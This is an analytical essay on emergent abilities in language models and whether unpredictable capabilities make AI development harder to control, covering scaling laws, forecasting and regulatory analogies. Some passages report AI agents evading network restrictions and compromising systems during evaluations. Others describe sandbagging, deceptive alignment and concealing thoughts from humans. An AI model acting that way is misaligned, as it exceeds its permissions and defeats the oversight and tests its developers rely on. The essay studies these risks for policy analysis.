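# Do Unpredictable Emergent Abilities Make AI Development Harder to Control?

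## Emergent abilities in language models

In artificial intelligence, emergent abilities are abilities that larger models have but small models lack, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The term came into wide use in 2022, mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Arithmetic was the standard early example. OpenAI built its GPT-3 models in a range of sizes, and the small ones almost never added two three-digit numbers correctly. The largest usually did, though nobody had set out to teach the models addition. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how real such jumps are and whether they make AI development harder to control.

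### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The parameters start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter so that the token that came next would have had a slightly higher probability. This process repeats across billions of tokens.

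Loss is the number that training reduces. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. Averaged over a large body of text that the model has not trained on, loss measures how badly the model predicts text in general.

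Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell along a simple curve. With enough data and training, it followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Similar formulas, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050, tie loss to the amount of data and to the computing power spent on training. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law.

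Those small exponents suggest meagre returns, but the curves are useful because they hold over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few cheap models to predict how an expensive one will perform, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The details of the first laws were soon revised. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 training runs, found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used, and that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model built on that principle, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget. This finding corrected the recommended balance of size and data, but loss remained predictable.

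A year later, the method worked on GPT-4, then the most capable model in the world. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results.

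### Benchmarks and metrics

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can do tasks such as writing a working program or answering a medical question. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. MMLU, which comes up often in this debate, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to law; random guessing scores 25%. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. HumanEval asks for short Python programs. Testers often put a few worked examples before the question, a practice known as few-shot prompting, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

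A metric is a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score, and the same outputs can score very differently under different metrics. Suppose a model adds 347 and 285 and answers 633 instead of 632. The score is zero under exact match, a common metric that gives credit only for a fully correct answer, but two thirds if each digit is scored separately. Other metrics use the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, regardless of what it wrote. Much of the later dispute is about the choice of metric, because some researchers hold that the reported jumps are artefacts of that choice.

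### What researchers reported in 2022

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that although a model's overall loss had become predictable, its abilities could not be predicted individually. The paper, from the AI company Anthropic, gathered published results in which overall loss had fallen smoothly while a particular ability had risen sharply. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. (OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those last two sizes, so it is unknown how accuracy rose between them.) Similarly, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, while the full model scored 60%.

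A model's average performance can improve smoothly even when its performance on one task jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of all the text the model learns to predict. If one task in a thousand goes from complete failure to 80% success, that changes the average success rate over the thousand by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is much easier to forecast than a given day's.

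A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published the definition that most later work uses, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and one could not have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. On a graph of score against training computation, such an ability shows a long flat stretch near chance followed by a steep rise.

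One arithmetic test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply above chance at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications, the usual unit of training computation). LaMDA, a Google model, showed the same jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with roughly 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

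The paper's most instructive case is Word in Context, a vocabulary test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a differently designed model of similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, with up to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM scored above chance, so more scale had been enough. The people who knew GPT-3 best had drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion from results that had not improved with scale.

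Wei and colleagues recognized that these thresholds can vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while the larger LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on how developers build and train the model, so a threshold observed in one family of models does not reliably predict the threshold in another.

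OpenAI also found GPT-4's loss easier to predict than some of its abilities. It successfully forecast both the loss and the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval coding problems, the latter using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a decision separately from its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

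The particular tests are now dated. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and nobody now doubts that frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence, can add three-digit numbers. But *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, still teaches the definition of emergence, while warning that other researchers dispute that the abilities appear suddenly.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

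"Emergence" also has an older, broader meaning in the field, and the two are often confused. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed." An ability is emergent in this sense if nobody designed it. The paper's example is GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, which its developers had neither specifically trained it to do nor anticipated.

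By that standard, almost everything a neural network can do is emergent. Programmers choose the network's structure and training procedure, but they don't write in the rule that a verb needs an object or the fact that apples grow on trees. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built." An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls emergence the rule in deep learning for the same reason.

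In the sense that Wei and colleagues made popular, an emergent ability is one that appears abruptly as models grow. This is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody programmed the ability, and far fewer abilities satisfy it. A model's grammar is emergent in the broad sense even if it improved a little with every increase in size. A writer who goes from "nobody programmed these abilities" to "so they can appear without warning" has therefore switched definitions. Smooth improvement, in turn, would not show that anyone had designed the ability or understood how it works. CSET traces some of the public confusion to this switch and to exaggeration in the press, citing a *60 Minutes* voiceover about systems "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have."

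Wei and colleagues somewhat conflate two problems when they call emergent tasks unpredictable. One is that the scores cannot be extrapolated. The other is that training never explicitly included those tasks and nobody knows everything a model can do. The second problem is real, but it has nothing to do with the shape of a curve. Ganguli and colleagues describe it separately, explaining that a finished model may have an ability that stays unknown until somebody happens to type the input that brings it out.

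Scientists who study complex systems find both usages loose. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system's parts organise themselves so that a new and simpler description predicts the whole, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking each molecule. Their account does not require a sudden change. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as physicists have understood it. These researchers may well be right about the word, but the question of control depends on whether abilities arrive suddenly and whether anyone can forecast them.

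### Sharpness and unpredictability

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties. Sharpness is how abruptly a measured ability rises as models grow or as training proceeds, while unpredictability means that forecasts made beforehand fail. The 2022 definition from Wei and colleagues joins them with a "thus": small models lack the ability, and thus nobody can predict it by extrapolating their performance. The inference is sound, since chance-level scores don't show when performance will start to improve, but it rules out only forecasts that extrapolate from those scores. Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence from a blog post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022), which did not require emergence to be sharp. It used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" only for the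 sharp ones.

Abrupt jumps in language models' abilities can be predicted, at least in favourable conditions. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave extra training on a task to models that still scored at chance on it. The jump then appeared in weaker models than before, and using more training data shifted it further. From the size of that shift, they predicted where models without the extra training would jump, in some cases from models with a quarter of the necessary computing power. They tested this mainly on benchmarks where larger models had already made the jump, so the answers were known. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) made predictions within single training runs, using 30 very small networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each network abruptly gained the ability to continue a repeated sequence,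 at a somewhat different time, and a change inside the network preceded it by about 15% of the run. Howe had the considerable advantage of already knowing which internal change to look for.

Abilities that change gradually but are still hard to predict get less attention. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that while loss can follow a smooth curve, scores on individual tasks may climb steadily, level off or get worse with scale, and no simple family of formulas fits them all. If a score levels off halfway, a forecaster who had extended its early rise would be badly wrong, even though the score never jumped. CSET recounts a forecasting competition that Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which participants greatly underestimated how well language models would score on certain tasks by 2022. Steady improvement at a faster pace than expected could produce that kind of error.

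Whether an ability improves smoothly or suddenly does not show whether anyone could have forecast it. Both sides of the dispute over AI development tend to treat these as the same question. One side argues that AI development is hard to control because large models sometimes gain abilities that nobody forecast, so developers and governments cannot have safeguards ready for them. The other argues that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure abilities, so progress is gradual and people will see the dangers coming.

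## What controlling AI development would require

Controlling AI development means that developers and governments can decide which abilities they create and when, and can have safeguards ready for those abilities. Much of the writing on AI control concerns only whether people can steer or stop a particular system while it runs. *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026), for instance, calls a system controllable if higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect it during operation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists similar powers, though it extends the idea of control to regulators and audits.

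Controlling AI development is different from controlling existing models. A company could reliably shut down any model it runs without knowing what its next training run will produce. A government that banned all training runs above a certain size would have a good deal of control over development, even if the chatbots already on sale often failed to follow instructions.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, so astronomers don't control the sunrise even though they can predict it to the second. On this account, achieving a goal requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a forecast supplies at most the sensing. The paper also treats control as relative to a particular person or organization,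 so a company may control its own AI development while its government does not.

### Foresight and feedback

Control by foresight means acting on a forecast before an ability exists. A developer that expects its next model to be good at designing viruses might build filters and tighten security before training it, or not train it at all. Control by feedback means advancing in steps, measuring which new abilities have appeared after each step, and correcting or stopping when the results are bad.

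Controlling AI development through foresight requires a forecast that is early and specific enough to act on. Controlling it through feedback does not require a forecast, but it does require tests that detect a dangerous ability when a model has it, and steps between models small enough that no single one causes a disaster. The step between the two largest GPT-3 models was large, since most of the ability to add three-digit numbers appeared within it, although a jump in that ability was harmless.

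Finally, someone has to be able to halt an AI system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control, which is whether people can monitor and halt the system at all, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to halt it. The paper observes that outside evaluators of AI companies can currently examine and warn but can't stop anything. Some decisions are also irreversible, so stopping is useful only before they are made.

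### Four things to predict

People who call AI predictable or unpredictable may be referring to any of four things: how capable models will be overall, when a particular ability will appear, which abilities will appear at all, or how a model will behave. Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others.

- **The general level of ability.** OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss gave it no way to foresee the model's turnaround on Hindsight Neglect.
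- **The date of a named ability.** Howe's forecasts for small networks concerned one ability chosen in advance, and they gave no hint of what else a network might learn.
- **Which abilities will appear.** Entrants in Steinhardt's forecasting competition knew exactly which tasks to think about, and their forecasts were still far too low.
- **How a model will behave.** Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount from a United Nations panel's brief. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, so it had obviously foreseen that models might have some. That did not enable it to foresee where the agents would use it.

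Predicting behaviour would not settle the other questions either. A developer might know for certain that a model will refuse to write malware and have no idea how good the malware would be if somebody removed the refusals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also distinguish ability from propensity in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they argue that showing a system can do a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. The dispute over emergent abilities is mostly about which abilities will appear and when, so even resolving it completely would leave open how a model will behave.

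### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between a usable warning of an ability and the ability's arrival. Response time is the time needed to prepare safeguards or to stop. A warning makes control possible only if lead time exceeds response time. The arguments on both sides of the dispute depend on this comparison, but whether abilities emerge suddenly or gradually affects only lead time.

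Suppose a company learns on 1 January that a model due on 1 April will be able to break into well-defended networks. The safeguards take six months to build, so they will not be ready until 1 July, three months after the model, even though the forecast was accurate. The company could close the gap by forecasting three months earlier, building the safeguards twice as fast, or holding the model back until July. If it can instead halt the training run within a week, three months' warning is ample.

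Gradual progress therefore does not guarantee control. If a score climbs steadily for two years, there is time for a six-month engineering project but not for a law that takes three years to pass. A sudden jump is not necessarily a disaster if the developer has a month's notice and can stop within a week.

People also have to understand the warning. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A similar delay would cut the three-month warning in the example to about one month. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general ratio from one incident, but they argue that companies should record such delays, along with how long each model takes to build and to check.

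With control by feedback, the first warning may be a test result showing that the ability is already there. The time available to respond then runs from the test until somebody could use the ability to do harm, or until the next, stronger model arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between consequential changes to deployed systems with the time needed to assess each change and respond. If a company makes a consequential change every four months and a single team needs six months to deal with each, the team finishes with the first change six months after it arrives, the second after eight months and the third after ten, and the delay keeps growing. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this lag does not prove that safeguards have failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and the company can postpone deployment.

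### Attempts at a formal definition

A few researchers have tried to express all this in mathematics. Sienicki and Sienicki define a capability–control gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control for society's capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. They are candid that the two quantities have no common scale, so nobody can carry out the subtraction. Even if somebody could, a widening gap might still leave a comfortable margin, while a constant one might have been unsafe all along. Lead time and response time are cruder, but both come in months.

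Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, are more ambitious. They give emergence and controllability separate mathematical conditions. Emergence, in their sense, occurs when a small amount of ability feeds on itself strongly enough to grow to a stable level. Controllability depends on a ratio, which in simplified notation is

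R = (μV + dV/dt) / I

Here V is the variety of things the system does, μ is the rate at which oversight decays (through staff turnover, for example), and I is the oversight that new effort adds. Oversight holds if R is below 1. Because neither condition implies the other, Li and Lu conclude that a more capable system is not automatically more controllable.

The conclusion is plausible, but the mathematics does little to support it. The two conditions are independent because Li and Lu built them from different quantities. They concede that they have not shown this independence in real systems or verified any of their claims on one. In their theory, the effort oversight requires grows only with the logarithm of the range of tasks, whereas the effort for the audits they cite grows faster. They also use "control" to mean permitting or blocking a system's actions, not controlling AI development.

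The formula does capture one useful point, that fast growth in what a system does can overwhelm oversight that would be adequate if the system did not change. Some of their data also show how weak feedback can be. In two older trials, a single reviewer caught between 21% and 30% of errors, and at that rate it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss no more than 5%. For understanding control over development, though, the verbal definition from Chin and colleagues is more helpful than either set of equations.

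### The Collingridge dilemma

People worried that knowledge of a technology comes too late to be useful long before language models existed. The best-known version of this worry comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

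*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone knows the harms, but whole economies depend on cars, which makes change difficult. An AI developer may be worse off in one respect than the carmaker of 1908, who could not foresee the social effects of cars but did know what a car could do.

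Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better were doomed. He recommended control by feedback, which means making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists features that made technologies hard to correct in his case studies, including large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has all of these. Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. But a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers far more easily than a country can give up cars. It loses that option once it has published the model's parameters.

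Croy objects that feedback can't fully replace prediction. Monitoring and correction cost money, so somebody has to decide how much to buy and what to monitor. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for measuring air pollution, because nobody knew to look for it. This seems right, and it applies to AI, where a company tests for hacking or weapons knowledge because somebody guessed that those abilities might appear. But feedback requires only a rough list of harmful abilities worth checking for, without predictions of when they will appear.

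### Prediction and control outside AI

Drug regulation shows how much control is possible without good forecasts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs may go on sale in the United States, and companies usually test a drug in three phases before they apply. The phases typically involve 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then 300 to 3,000, according to the FDA's *Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017). Companies never submit for approval roughly nine in ten of the drugs they test in people. Forecasts are poor even late in the process. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* reports that about half of the drugs that reach the last stage fail.

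The FDA describes 22 products that looked promising in second-phase clinical trials but disappointed in the third phase. Two of them increased the problem they were meant to prevent. The agency chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The liver cancer drug brivanib shows why feedback needs valid measurement. In second-phase trials, scans showed that tumours had stopped growing in almost half of the patients. A third-phase trial then compared brivanib with the existing drug in more than 1,100 people, and median survival was 9.5 months with brivanib and 9.9 months with the existing drug. Tumour growth was a poor guide to survival, even though the scans had measured the tumours accurately.

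In both nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers struggle to calculate the chance of a rare, complicated failure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* still counts both as successes, and credits backup safety systems, competent operators and the lack of serious political opposition to strict rules. It considers early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, a more doubtful success. In the 1970s scientists paused their experiments, assessed the danger and resumed with tighter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened, but that may have been due to luck rather than these precautions.

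Carbon emissions are the opposite case. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, and they confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before governments took it up. The response has taken longer than that lead time. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projected that fossil emissions would fall by 0.4% that year, partly because of the energy shock from the Iran conflict. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, will still reach 43.3 billion tonnes. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, notes that this is the most in any year on record.

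Forecasts can make a trend harder to control. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners forecast growing demand and build extra capacity to meet it. Consumers then use the extra capacity, which makes the forecast come true.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the differences between such cases by treating knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it as separate requirements. Strong capacity can make up for weak knowledge, as in aviation, but decades of knowledge about carbon emissions did not make up for weak capacity to control them. The article places AI among technologies so diffuse and hard to define that both knowledge and capacity are weak. That judgement fits AI as a whole better than it fits the training of frontier models, which a few companies do at very large computing sites. Frontier training resembles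 nuclear power in this concentration, but no regulator requires developers to prove a model safe before they train it, and the companies are racing one another.

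## The argument that unpredictable abilities undermine control

The case that emergent abilities make AI development hard to control runs as follows:

1. As developers improve their models, the models gain abilities that nobody foresaw.
2. Some of those unforeseen abilities will be dangerous.
3. Developers test only for abilities that somebody has thought of.
4. Safeguards take time to build, and nobody can start building them without knowing what they are for.
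5. So some dangerous abilities will exist before anyone is ready for them.

People who make this argument usually state one or two of its steps and assume the rest. The argument requires some abilities to be both unforeseen and dangerous, so it is not enough for models to gain some of each kind. Its conclusion is fairly modest, since it leaves open how many such abilities there will be and how much harm they could do. Even if the conclusion is true, a developer that found such an ability promptly might still be able to withdraw the model.

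### Steinhardt's essays and the call for a pause

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, put forward an early version of this argument in a series of blog posts in January 2022. The main one, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, starts from the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Steinhardt identified four such changes in the history of AI. By the 1990s, storage was cheap enough for programs to learn translation from millions of example sentences, an idea that dated from 1949. By about 2015, computers were fast enough to make very deep neural networks practical. GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned out to be able to pick up tasks from a prompt. In 2021, researchers described "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples within about 1,000 steps but fails on new ones until, after around 100,000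 steps, it suddenly starts to solve them.

AI researchers mostly forecast by extending past trends. Steinhardt thought this approach undermined itself, because one of those trends was that surprises were becoming more frequent. He concluded that, when predicting which abilities will appear, people should expect "new qualitative behaviors that are not extrapolations of previous trends."

Four examples are thin support for this claim. Steinhardt acknowledges that the list may suffer from selection and recency bias, and in a separate *Appendix* calls extrapolating from it "pretty sketchy." Cheap storage and fast computers don't really belong on the list, because they changed which methods researchers could use and didn't involve a model surprising its makers. Steinhardt also relies on other sciences, especially biology, where emergence is very common. But that evidence concerns qualitative changes,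 some of which people can foresee.

Steinhardt's summary of the series, *More Is Different for AI*, warns that some failures might develop so quickly that "we can't safely wait for them to occur before addressing them." The main example, in Steinhardt's *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022), is a hypothetical behavior called deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only to protect some other goal, which it will pursue once people rely on it.

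The argument reached the general public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Other AI research could continue, since they wanted to step back only from the race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities."

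The letter offers no evidence about emergent abilities, and its complaint about unpredictability is broad. The signatories wrote that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems, which is mostly a complaint about behaviour. Their phrase "emergent capabilities" also expresses a worry about which abilities will come next. The letter's main contribution is to put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Under that rule, not knowing what a model will be able to do is a reason not to train it.

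### The unexpected capabilities problem

A few months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper. They describe an unexpected capabilities problem, in which "dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected," both during development and after release. They use "unpredictably" mainly to mean that it is hard to predict exactly when a particular ability will arise, and "undetected" to mean that a finished model may already have abilities nobody has found.

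For evidence of sudden jumps, they rely largely on the results that Wei and colleagues collected, and they acknowledge that other researchers attribute those jumps to the choice of metric. Their case for undetected abilities is the most durable part of the argument because it doesn't depend on that dispute. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Customers can often train a model further on their own data, and connecting it to a search engine or a calculator lets it do more.

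Undetected abilities also make safeguards harder to design. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a known danger, but safeguards against dangers nobody has identified have to be more general.

### The argument in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that draws on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, who chaired the report, also signed the open letter. They write that "specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily," and that researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

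The example of adding large numbers is a strange choice. Models improved sharply at it once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. Because the jump came from a change in the prompt, it is better evidence that existing models have undetected abilities than that larger models will bring surprises.

Bengio and colleagues strengthen the argument about testing. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they have performed worse in tests than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. Testers could therefore look for an ability and still miss it, whereas the simple version of the argument assumes that developers will find the abilities they look for. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

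Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a similar warning, but the abilities that worry him are hardly unforeseen. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause in AI development. He says a system would need only four kinds of skill to do this: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. According to a summary of the essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), he also regards these skills as very close to what companies deliberately train for.

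Irving is uncertain about two other things, the general level of ability AI will reach and how it will behave. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving thinks AI could reach superintelligence within two to three years. Irving also sees no compelling evidence that companies' plans for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions will still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman. Like the others, Irving expects the answers to come too late, so that "we will have to act despite the uncertainty."

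### How unforeseen the dangers are

The dangers cited in this debate have changed little. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities: letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Three of Irving's four skills have close counterparts on that list.

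Events since then fit the same pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. People had named that danger years earlier but could not reliably predict when models would pose it. They had also named hacking as a danger, but the speed at which models improved at it in 2026 still surprised people.

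The argument is better supported when limited to the claim that dangerous abilities arrive at times, and reach levels, that nobody foresaw. This version is less alarming, because people who know roughly which abilities to expect can start some of the work early. A software company can fix security flaws now without knowing when a model will be able to exploit them. The stronger claim, that models will acquire dangerous abilities that nobody has listed, may well be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It is also hard to test, because a listed category as broad as "evading human control" could cover much of what might go wrong.

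### Disappointing surprises

New models can also turn out less capable than expected. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will stall before 2030, for instance because larger training runs bring diminishing returns. Larger models have also sometimes done worse than smaller ones, as they did on the Hindsight Neglect task before GPT-4. A critic could fairly say that unpredictability is as much a reason to expect a disappointing model as a dangerous one.

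But good and bad surprises don't cancel out. If a model is worse at chemistry than its developer hoped, the developer loses money, but this does nothing to offset the harm from another model that helped somebody make a nerve agent. The argument therefore holds even if bad surprises are rare. Suppose each generation of models has an independent 5% chance of bringing a dangerous ability that nobody is prepared for. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such ability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, regardless of how many models fall short of expectations.

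The 5% figure is invented, and none of the argument's proponents offers a way to estimate the real one. At 0.1% per generation, the risk over ten generations would be about 1%, and the resources spent preparing for abilities that never arrive would matter much more. The objection therefore shows that we can infer very little about the size of the danger from unpredictability alone, though it doesn't show that unpredictability is harmless.

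### Why AI and not all research

Scientists can't predict their discoveries either. If unforeseen results were enough to make an activity uncontrollable, chemistry and most of medicine would be uncontrollable too.

One reply is that a model's abilities can spread much more easily than most discoveries. A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, so many more people can misuse a dangerous ability than could have created it. In February 2023 Meta let selected researchers download the parameters of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also build their own versions. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins,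 took about two years. Thieves might also steal a model before its release, and a developer that doesn't know what its model can do doesn't know how carefully to guard it.

The other reply is that some harms are permanent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues this about loss of control over AI systems. Training never gives a model exactly the objective its developers intended, partly because they cannot specify it perfectly and partly because the model learns from limited data. Strong optimisation can make this mismatch disastrous, and nobody can tell beforehand how much optimisation is too much. If people then lose control permanently, they have no chance to learn from the mistake.

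These replies answer the objection, but they also narrow the argument. Copying is mainly a problem when developers publish a model or fail to secure it, so it is a more direct reason for better security and more cautious release than for a halt to training. Permanent harm is also not unique to AI. The open letter's precedents for stopping a technology include human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The argument therefore condemns some research outside AI too, and its proponents seem to accept that.

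General-purpose AI differs from most hazardous research in its breadth. When researchers used a specialised drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues leave specialised systems like this out of their proposal because the people who build them intend the harm or can foresee it, which makes targeted rules workable. A company that trains a general-purpose model, however, might produce a similar ability while trying to build a better office assistant.

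### Acting without knowing

A third objection is that people who don't know what is coming can't know how to prepare for it, and general advice to be careful is too vague to serve as a policy. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks that forecasts of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless." Nine expert forecasters put the chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a group of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Some of the gap arises because the two forecasts cover different events and dates. Véliz's criticism still applies to Irving's 50%. Irving doesn't claim the figure is precise and uses it to highlight unresolved debates, but an unresolved debate about an outcome doesn't make its probability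 50%.

Steinhardt's work suggests that emergent abilities are partly predictable. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* offers two rules of thumb. The first is that an ability that would lower a model's training loss will probably emerge eventually, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex heuristics will tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. Steinhardt uses these rules to identify two worrying abilities, deceiving human supervisors and choosing actions for their long-term consequences. The rules help testers decide what to look for, although they don't indicate when an ability will appear, and the first excludes few abilities because almost any skill helps to predict some piece of text.

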